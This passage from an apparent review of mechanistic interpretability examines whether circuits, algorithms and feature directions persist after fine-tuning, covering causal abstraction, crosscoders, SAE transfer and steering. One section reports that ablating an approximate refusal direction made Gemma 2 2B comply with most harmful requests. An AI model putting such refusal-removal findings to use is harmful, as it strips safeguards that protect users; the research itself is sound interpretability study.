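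*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its steps and representations, and the implementation level covers the machinery that carries them out. Researchers can observe a neural network's implementation directly, but usually not its algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a good explanation has to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Applying the role criterion therefore requires a test of whether a network goes through the steps of a given algorithm.

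### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

The usual test is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a candidate algorithm written as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, the candidate could be

E = max(a − b, 0), y = b + E,

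where E is the excess of a over b. The algorithm has one inner variable, E, between the inputs and the output.

Next we need a map from the network's activations to the values of the variables. In the original network, E is the value of the hidden unit in slot 1. A variable can also depend on several units. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes four numbers and checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then whether the two answers agree. One hidden unit computes relu(x₁ − x₂) and another relu(x₂ − x₁). The variable "the first two are equal" maps to this pair of units. It is true when the units have the same value, which happens only when both are 0.

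The test uses *interchange interventions*. We pick a base input and a source input, then run the algorithm on the base with E set to the value it takes on the source. We do the same in the network, using the activations that the map assigns to E. This is activation patching, with the algorithm predicting what the patched network will output. With base (3, 5) and source (7, 2), E is 5 on the source, so the algorithm predicts 5 + 5 = 10. That isn't the right answer for either input, so a network is unlikely to produce it unless it uses E in the way the algorithm does. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions on which the network's output matches the prediction.

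The table gives the results for the original toy network and its three descendants, with two inputs in every combination.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Original | Moved (patching slot 2) | Mirrored | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (3, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 5) | (7, 2) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | (3, 5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| (7, 2) | (7, 2) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
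| Accuracy | | | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The moved network passes, as the role criterion requires. The mirrored and switched-off networks fail, but each still matches half the predictions. The moved network would also match half if we patched the idle slot 1, because patching an idle unit changes nothing and two of the four predictions are the ordinary outputs. An accuracy of 50% or 60% therefore means little without a comparison.

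No other map would help the mirrored network, because its activations don't determine E, which the algorithm needs. On the inputs (7, 2) and (7, 5), its hidden unit is 0 and its direct connection carries 7, so its activations are identical, but E is 5 for the first input and 2 for the second. The network does pass perfectly for the algorithm "start from a and add the excess of b".

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outcomes under interventions do not by themselves show where in the network each variable sits. The stricter version of causal abstraction, called constructive, therefore gives each variable its own block of activations. Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a network that had learned to compare two pairs. The researchers found no match when they treated groups of hidden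 units as variables, but they found one after rotating the activation space so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradually adjusting it until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

To find out whether an algorithm survived further training, one would run this test on both the base model and the further-trained model, fitting a separate map for each. Prakash and colleagues ran a partial version of this on the heads that track boxes, testing predictions about single groups of heads rather than a complete algorithm.

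### Heads that come and go during pretraining

Tigges and colleagues come closest to following one algorithm through training. They studied Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They did not study fine-tuning, but each checkpoint can serve as the base model for later ones. At each checkpoint, they scored edges with a gradient-based method like that of Wang and colleagues, and kept the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

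They began with the fully trained Pythia-160M and worked out how it completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass this information to S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John), which steer the name-mover heads towards the other name. The name movers copy that name to the end, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

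They then measured how much the model depended on each step. For the step from S-inhibition heads to name movers, for example, they disrupted the S-inhibition heads' output only where it reached the name movers, and recorded the drop in the logit difference, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". They divided this by the drop from disrupting everything upstream of the name movers in the same way. If the two drops were 1.2 and 2.0, the step would score 60%. A head counted towards a step only if it passed a test for the relevant function at that checkpoint and disrupting it made the model worse.

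Once the circuit had formed, the scores changed little. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the output. No score shifted sharply when individual heads changed function, and the pattern held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the set of components in the circuits kept changing, and it changed considerably even late in pretraining for one of the other tasks, choosing the right pronoun.

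This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change, but it has gaps. The measurements start from the algorithm at the end of training, so they can show whether its steps were already in place earlier, but they wouldn't reveal a second algorithm running alongside it. A score of 50% means that something else accounts for half of the effect. The scores measure how much influence passes along a route, not what information the route carries, although the tests of individual heads partly address this.

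Tigges and colleagues also did not trace the algorithm for the other tasks. In Pythia-160M, for example, heads that find the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11, help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. L5H9 was the main head of this kind until late in training, when it lost this function just as L11H0 gained it. The same function seems to have moved to a different head, but nobody measured whether the rest of the circuit stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms and so show less stability.

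### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Tigges and colleagues had to work out the algorithm before they could follow it, but Sun and Toneva look for a way to compare two models without first working out their algorithms. They call an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail an *interpretation*, and any model that fits the description an *implementation* of it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

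Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so their procedure, Congruity, samples them. It takes a model and finds components that make no difference to the task. Altering these gives a new model that should still run the same algorithm. For two models, h₁ and h₂, Congruity sets a counter s to 0 and then repeats the following steps n times:

1. Make two variants of h₁ and two variants of h₂.
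2. Take one variant of h₁. If it is at least as close to the other variant of h₁ as it is to a variant of h₂, add 1 to s.
3. Take one variant of h₂. If it is at least as close to the other variant of h₂ as it is to a variant of h₁, add 1 to s.

The procedure returns 1 − |s/n − 1|. How close two variants are depends on how well a linear transformation can map one's hidden activations to the other's, in the direction where the fit is worse.

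If both models run the same algorithm, a variant should be no closer to its sibling than to a variant of the other model. Each comparison then adds 1 about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If the sibling is closer in 90 of 100 rounds for h₁ and 80 of 100 for h₂, s/n is 1.7 and the score is 0.3. One weakness is that the two counts can offset each other. If siblings are always closer for h₁ and never for h₂, s/n is again 1 and the score is perfect, although the two sets of variants plainly differ. This could happen if the variants of h₁ lie close together and those of h₂ are scattered widely around them.

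Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on their six hand-built designs for checking a list for missing or repeated numbers. One design sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another counts how many others are smaller than each number and looks for ties. The variants of each design had 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer and, after training, responded to interventions as the original program would. Scores were high between variants of the same design, intermediate between different sorting designs, and close to 0 between sorting and counting designs, which suggests that Congruity can also detect partial similarity.

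Sun and Toneva then tested congruity in real language models on the task of naming who receives something. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models consistently use a different one. Average congruity fit this grouping, at 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence than the test on hand-built models because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were also closer to one of the GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

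Their theory also shows how much similar activations can establish. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the greatest distances between two implementations of each interpretation. Sun and Toneva prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,

where d is the distance between the two models' activations, Δ bounds the difference in their outputs, and ω, δ₁ and δ₂ are errors from summarising a circuit by its activations. A loosely described algorithm has very different implementations, so κ is large and a small d guarantees little.

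None of these tests compares a base model with a model fine-tuned from it, and the score could be misleading in that case. Fine-tuning may shift activations throughout the model for reasons unrelated to the task. If no linear transformation can undo the shift, and if it is larger than the scatter among the base model's own variants, those variants will always be closer to each other than to the fine-tuned model, and the score will fall towards 0 even though the algorithm is unchanged. One could measure the size of this effect by fine-tuning a hand-built model whose algorithm is known.

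### One network, many algorithms

The role criterion assumes that we can tell which algorithm a network runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

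They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they tried every circuit and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each, they looked for ways to assign its units logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with every unit's activation. They found an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of units that passed the interchange test perfectly. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

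The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations.

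Much of this variety does not matter for the role criterion. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but the role criterion ignores location. Problems arise when different algorithms pass the tests in the same network. Suppose algorithms A and B pass in a base model, and B and C pass in its fine-tuned descendant. Two researchers could then run correct experiments and disagree, because one who tests only A will report that training destroyed the mechanism, while one who tests only B will report that it survived.

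One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That may be enough for a researcher studying one model, but it doesn't settle whether two models run the same algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter standards. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states, including those of the units it leaves out, and in checking it by several independent methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single true explanation in terms of its internal structure. If they are right, the interchange test is too weak to find it, and passing the test is evidence that a network runs an algorithm, but not proof.

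No one knows how far these results apply to language models, which are far too large to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues tested a network somewhat larger than those behind these results, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

### Maps that fit anything

A second problem lies in the map from activations to variables. If the map may be as complicated as we like, it can do the algorithm's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under five assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The assumptions are that:

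- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- every output is reachable from some activations in each layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on every input producing different activations, so that the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to find the value each of the algorithm's variables should have, and store those values in new coordinates. When an intervention changes one of those coordinates, the map can translate the result back into activations that make the network give the predicted output. The theorem doesn't apply to the toy network because its hidden layer doesn't keep all inputs distinct. In the original network, for example, (1, 5) and (3, 5) produce the same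 activations. Transformers generally lack this exemption, since Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps every input distinct, if one ignores rounding.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange accuracy with the most complex map. They then tested Pythia models against an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With a complex map, models with random weights reached 100%. So the map can succeed even when the network does not solve the task, although the theorem had assumed that it does. Pythia-410M began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including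 the earlier ones. By this test, the network would implement the algorithm before any training and would still implement it after any further training.

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, and they illustrate the need for this with a small circuit that compares two pairs. One of its variables records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that record. A second variable computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Under a suitable map, this circuit still implements the step-by-step algorithm. But changing the unused record doesn't affect the final answer, so imitating a change in the answer for the first pair requires rewriting the rule that computes the second variable. Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit checks the pairs one at a time.

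Researchers usually allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. Testing the map on new cases also helps. A complex map that Sutter and colleagues fitted on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set, so it was not a general way of reading the model's activations.

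A test restricted to linear maps will miss anything that a network stores in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks can learn to store the order of a sequence in the sizes of their activations, where a linear map cannot read it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained model. If further training changed a quantity from a linear to a non-linear form, someone using this test would wrongly conclude that the algorithm was gone, when only its encoding had changed.

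Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose we add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. An experimenter could then patch along a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the activations by 1 along both gender and number. The change along number can turn "the man … is" into "the man … are", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb.

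The researchers found features of this kind in real models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy with a linear map is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. In the imagined case, deleting the gender neuron would reveal the mistake, because no output would change. This check is harder in a trained model, where the direction may also serve another purpose.

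A claim that an algorithm survived fine-tuning is much more convincing if the same search fails on a model that should not have the algorithm, such as one with random weights or an early checkpoint that can't do the task. It also helps to fit the map between activations and the algorithm's variables once, on the base model, and apply it unchanged to the descendant, because fitting a new map to each model could itself produce the match. A fixed map can succeed only if training left the relevant activations in much the same form. This test is stricter than the role criterion, since a model could change how it encodes a variable and still use it in the same way.

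### How finely to describe the algorithm

Even with sound maps, whether two circuits count as the same depends on the level of detail at which we describe them. Sun and Toneva prove that if we allow any level, two models that give the same outputs on a task count as equivalent whatever happens inside them. We can describe both as a single step that turns the input into the output, so the role criterion is then no stricter than the behaviour criterion.

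At the other extreme, a description that mentions every component makes the role criterion equivalent to the parts criterion. For the circuit in Pythia-160M, the answer depends on how detailed the description is. If we describe it as "find the repeated name, then copy the other one", it is the same circuit as in the larger Pythia models. If we also say which types of head detect the repetition, it is a different circuit, because the larger models use duplicate-token heads, which react to a word that has occurred before, and Pythia-160M doesn't use them. If we add that L4H6 does the copying, the circuit in Pythia-160M isn't even the same as it was earlier in training.

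In causal abstraction, the level of detail depends partly on the algorithm's variables and partly on the maps. The mirrored toy network fails for "b plus the excess of a" because we required the algorithm's a and b to match the network's a and b, as Sutter and colleagues did in their 2025 paper. If the map may exchange the inputs, the mirrored network passes perfectly, because it treats b as the original treats a. Passing is the right result if we only want to know whether the network works by adding an excess, but the wrong one if we plan to alter the hidden unit, because the unit stands for opposite gaps in the two networks.

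So the description has to be fine enough that some network with the same outputs would fail the test, and the researcher should choose the description before looking at the further-trained model. Otherwise the researcher can switch to a coarser description whenever a finer one fails, and the algorithm will seem to survive any training. Prakash and colleagues' conclusion about Llama-7B holds at the level of "these heads carry the object" and "these heads carry its position". Patching within one model can't show whether fine-tuning changed how the heads encode a position, since the encoding is the same on both sides of the patch. Only their patching between models provides evidence about that.

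## The same feature directions

How a model encodes a quantity matters most to people who want to read or change that quantity from outside, because their tools work on directions. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept by measuring how far the model's activations lie along one direction. A *steering vector* is a direction added to the activations to strengthen a behaviour, or subtracted to weaken it. A *dictionary* is a long list of directions, each meant to stand for one concept, that researchers use to break an activation down into those concepts. If further training changes the direction for a concept, a probe fitted on the base model will misread the later model, even if the same heads still run the same algorithm. The probe may well keep working when different heads write to the direction, as long as the direction itself hasn't changed.

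The usual measure of how far two directions agree is *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√d of 0, which is 0.026 for a model with 1,536 numbers per token in its residual stream. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore far above chance, but it can still be too low for a tool that relies on the old direction. For example, if a feature's direction after training has a cosine of 0.74 with the steering vector from before, the part of each push along the feature's new direction is 74% as large as the whole push. The part at right angles is 67% as large, and it affects whatever other features lie in that direction.

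A common way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. The researcher averages a model's activations over inputs with some property, does the same for inputs without it, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). If further training moves the first average to (3, 2) and leaves the second unchanged, the direction becomes (2, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one.

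### A direction estimated before training

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, estimated a direction before training and checked whether it still mattered afterwards. They studied grounding, which is whether a model follows a text in its prompt when the text contradicts what the model has memorised. For example, a prompt might contain a text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, followed by a question about where the tower is.

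Their main starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-trained, and they trained it further with nine recipes. Five used GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Three used SFT and one used DPO. They tested the models on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew. Among answers that gave either the fact stated in the prompt or the memorised one, the starting model followed the prompt 56% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the GRPO models, 62% for the model given SFT on contradictory texts, and 65% for the DPO model. On questions of the kind used in DPO training, the rate rose from 59% before that training to 96% after it.

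Gupta and Gupta computed the grounding direction from the residual stream at the last token in layer 21 of 28. They took the mean over the questions on which the starting model followed the prompt and subtracted the mean over those it answered from memory. They estimated the direction again in four of the trained models, and its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.915 and 0.984. They also tracked the direction during DPO, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.968 at every checkpoint. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 58% to 93% by step 160 of 800 and ended at 96%.

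The heads that mattered most for grounding hardly changed either. The researchers switched off each of the 336 heads in turn, in the starting model and in six trained ones, and listed the eight with the largest effect on grounding. Each trained model's list shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's, while the list for a matching task of answering from memory shared none. The overlap is not very informative for the two GRPO models they checked, because their grounding had barely improved and there was little change to explain. It is more informative for SFT and DPO.

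Gupta and Gupta tested whether the direction has any effect by adding it to the starting model's activations and subtracting it from the trained models' activations. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of the same length. The table covers questions the model could answer from memory before the intervention, and gives the share on which it answered with only the fact stated in the prompt.

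| Model | Intervention | With a random direction | With the grounding direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Added | 0.460 | 0.569 |
| After DPO | Subtracted | 0.701 | 0.425 |
| After SFT on contradictory texts | Subtracted | 0.672 | 0.267 |

The direction clearly affects grounding in all three models, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain from training depends on it. The starting model scores 0.467 without any intervention, and the SFT model falls well below that when the direction is subtracted, so the subtraction must have removed some of the grounding the model had before training as well as what training added. It also made the DPO model give neither answer in 41% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction.

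The other test runs the opposite way and measures how much of DPO's gain steering can reproduce in the starting model. The starting model followed the prompt on 64 of 137 questions, and the DPO model did so on 104. Steering at the largest strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects raised the starting model's count to 78, which recovers 14 of the 40 extra questions, or 35%. Stronger steering recovered 40% but disturbed the model's other predictions more than the researchers allowed, and even stronger steering did worse.

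The other 65% could have several explanations. Steering adds the same amount for every question, while training can add a lot for some questions and nothing for others, so a better-targeted push along the same direction might recover more. Other directions may also contribute. Gupta and Gupta found a second one, the difference between activations with and without a text in the prompt, which has a cosine of only 0.146 with the first. In three of four tests, either direction kept its effect while they blocked the other. DPO may also have built something new that neither direction captures, which they say they can't rule out. There is good evidence that DPO used a direction the model already had, but it doesn't show that DPO used nothing else.

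Not all directions are this stable. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared several base models with their post-trained versions. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and interventions using it transferred from the base models to the post-trained ones. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had limited effect in the post-trained model.

### Features that seem to exist in only one model

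These comparisons need someone to choose a concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a way to find directions without choosing. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers then work out what a direction might stand for from the inputs on which it is active. A *crosscoder* does the same for two models at once. For the middle layer of a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it, the reconstructions are

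x̂_base = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ_base + b_base and x̂_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ_chat + b_chat,

where fⱼ is the activity of feature j on the input, b_base and b_chat are constants, and dⱼ_base and dⱼ_chat are the feature's directions in the two models. The activity is the same number for both models, but the two directions can differ in length and angle.

If a feature's direction has a length of zero in the base model, the crosscoder never uses it to reconstruct that model's activations, which suggests that the feature exists only in the chat model. If the lengths in the two models are similar, the feature counts as shared. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, applied this to a pair of models similar to a smaller version of Claude 3 Sonnet. The cosines between the two directions of shared features peaked near 1, but some were much lower and a few were negative.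 The researchers interpret the low cosines as the same features being used differently. By the direction criterion, those features have changed, even though their lengths classify them as shared.

The label "chat-only" can also be wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed. The usual crosscoder learns by reducing its squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty,

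λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖),

which discourages it from using many features at once. This penalty produces two kinds of false chat-only feature.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction gives an error of 0.3² = 0.09. Including it in full removes that error but adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and including part of it also gives a total loss above 0.09. In the chat model, leaving the concept out gives a loss of 1, while including it at strength 0.6 gives only 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the feature a length of 0.6 in the chat model and zero in the base model, although the base model has the concept too.

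The second is *latent decoupling*, where "latent" is another word for a dictionary feature. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A single shared feature adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same inputs together add λ + λ, the same amount, so the loss doesn't favor the shared one.

Minder and colleagues detect both shrinkage and decoupling with *latent scaling*. For each model, they find the multiple β of the feature's contribution in the chat model, fⱼ · dⱼ_chat, that best fits the activations. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that both have equally. To detect shrinkage, they fit β to the part of the activations that the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained. This ratio is 0.3 in the example. To detect decoupling, they fit β to the crosscoder's reconstruction,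 where a high ratio means that other features supply the concept to the base model. They count a feature as chat-specific only if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the usual crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed this test. The first ratio reached about 0.5 for some of these features, and the second was often in the same range as for shared features. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature had nearly the same direction as a base-only feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

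Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features in each batch of inputs. This rule favours a shared feature over a pair of twins, because the twins take up two places instead of one. The new crosscoder's chat-only features mostly passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user, for personal questions to the model and for several kinds of harmful request. The researchers also took the features that looked most chat-specific, added them to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They ranked these features by length, and the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's own predictions over the first nine tokens, while the other half removed 6%. For the usual crosscoder, ranking by length didn't separate the important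 features from the rest.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and miss features that exist in only one model. When room in the dictionary is limited, training favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, they recovered more of the features that existed in only one model, generally with more false alarms. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that what a crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for about 60% of the difference between Gemma's base and chat versions, as did what it reconstructed. An SAE trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations accounted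 for 88%.

So the number of new features a crosscoder finds depends heavily on how the crosscoder was trained. Even a genuine chat-only feature might not be a new direction. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that training created from an old one that has become active on different inputs, because both models share a single activation value per feature.

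### Base dictionaries on tuned models

One can also train an SAE on the base model alone and apply it unchanged to the later model. It can reconstruct the later model's activations well only if they are still sums of roughly the same feature directions.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inserted an SAE trained on Mistral-7B into the instruction-tuned version, so the rest of the model ran on the reconstructed activations. The model predicted text almost as well as with an SAE trained on its own activations. The same held for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the method failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, which the researchers left out of most tests. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a similar success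 for Gemma 2 9B and suggests that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next token.

Later work extends this to other kinds of model and training. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model also worked on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base still reconstructed the model's activations well after RL on mathematics and code, and that the features often active before and after RL overlapped substantially.

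It is less clear how much a good reconstruction establishes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good reconstruction also doesn't show when each feature is active or what it does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers applied an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model to its post-trained versions. When Dumas and colleagues used a base SAE to look for features specific to Gemma's chat version, they couldn't interpret the ones they found.

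Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured how well base SAEs fit and which features were active in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from ordinary text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised the share of variation the base SAE left unexplained by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added only 2 or 3 more, so most of the loss came from the text rather than from fine-tuning. They then gave both models the same text and picked out the tokens on which the models' activations differed most. On those tokens, the base SAE still captured much of what was distinctive about the chat model, but the sets of active features in the two models had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5.

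They tested whether such shifts matter by studying refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they listed the 64 features of the base SAE that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The two lists shared only 5 features. They combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's list made the chat model comply with about 90% of harmful requests, as effective as removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the one built from the base model's list left the chat model safe on about 70% of them.

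Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. This seems right for the 64 features that worked, since their directions come from the base model's dictionary. But their combination had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so most of that direction lies outside those features. That part could consist of other base features or something new.

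### A direction that works only after training

In the refusal case, old features respond to new inputs. A feature can also keep its direction but gain a new effect, and then the direction and role criteria give different results.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model working through a problem stops and tries another approach, often with the word "Wait". They compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. They collected the fine-tuned model's solutions to 300 problems, had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the model backtracked, and fed the same solutions to both models. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before a backtracking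 sentence and subtracting the average over all sentences. This window falls mostly at the start of the preceding sentence, so the direction can't just record that the word "Wait" has appeared.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength. Random noise and steering vectors for other kinds of sentence had much weaker effects in the reasoning model. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so its effect must depend on later layers of the reasoning model.

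By the direction criterion, the part of the circuit at layer 10 survived, because much the same direction existed before reasoning training. By the role criterion it did not, because pushing along the direction causes backtracking only in the reasoning-trained model. Whatever turns the signal into a change of approach came from reasoning training, or at least became effective only then. In the grounding case the two criteria agree, since adding the direction to the untrained model also increased grounding. Steering the base model is therefore a useful test of whether training strengthened a circuit or connected an old direction to something new.

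This example calls for caution. A cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, while the grounding direction stayed within 15 degrees of its starting point throughout DPO. The direction in this example was also present in most contexts in the reasoning model and didn't reliably predict when the model would backtrack. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature's activation to predict the concept as well as affect it, so this direction is not a backtracking feature in either model. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently, and that it is one of several signals for backtracking. Although they studied only one reasoning model, they show that a causally effective direction in a tuned model can predate the behaviour it controls, so finding the direction in the base model is not evidence that the behaviour's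 circuit was there.

### When the whole space turns

All these comparisons assume the two models use the same coordinates. Suppose a model has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training rotates the whole space by 90 degrees. The directions become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each feature's cosine with its old direction is 0, and a probe for the second feature now reads the first. But the two features are still at right angles to each other, and if every later component that reads from this space rotates with it, the model's outputs don't change. Moving the toy network's hidden unit from slot 1 to slot 2 is the simplest case of such a change in coordinates.

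The same holds for any number of features. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, then WᵀW contains the products between every pair of them, and Shi and colleagues call this matrix the feature geometry. A rotation R turns W into RW, and

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation. The strict direction criterion, which compares each direction with its former self, says that everything has changed. A looser version, which compares the relations between directions, says that nothing has.

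Separately developed models often represent similar features in different directions. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compares pairs of models of the same width. The cosines between their activations were extremely low, but the models scored high on centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that rotations leave unchanged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the best-fitting rotation to carry steering vectors from one model to another. The rotated vectors had 81% to 92% of the effect of vectors carried over by the best linear map. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear map plus a constant shift to move whole SAEs between models of different sizes.

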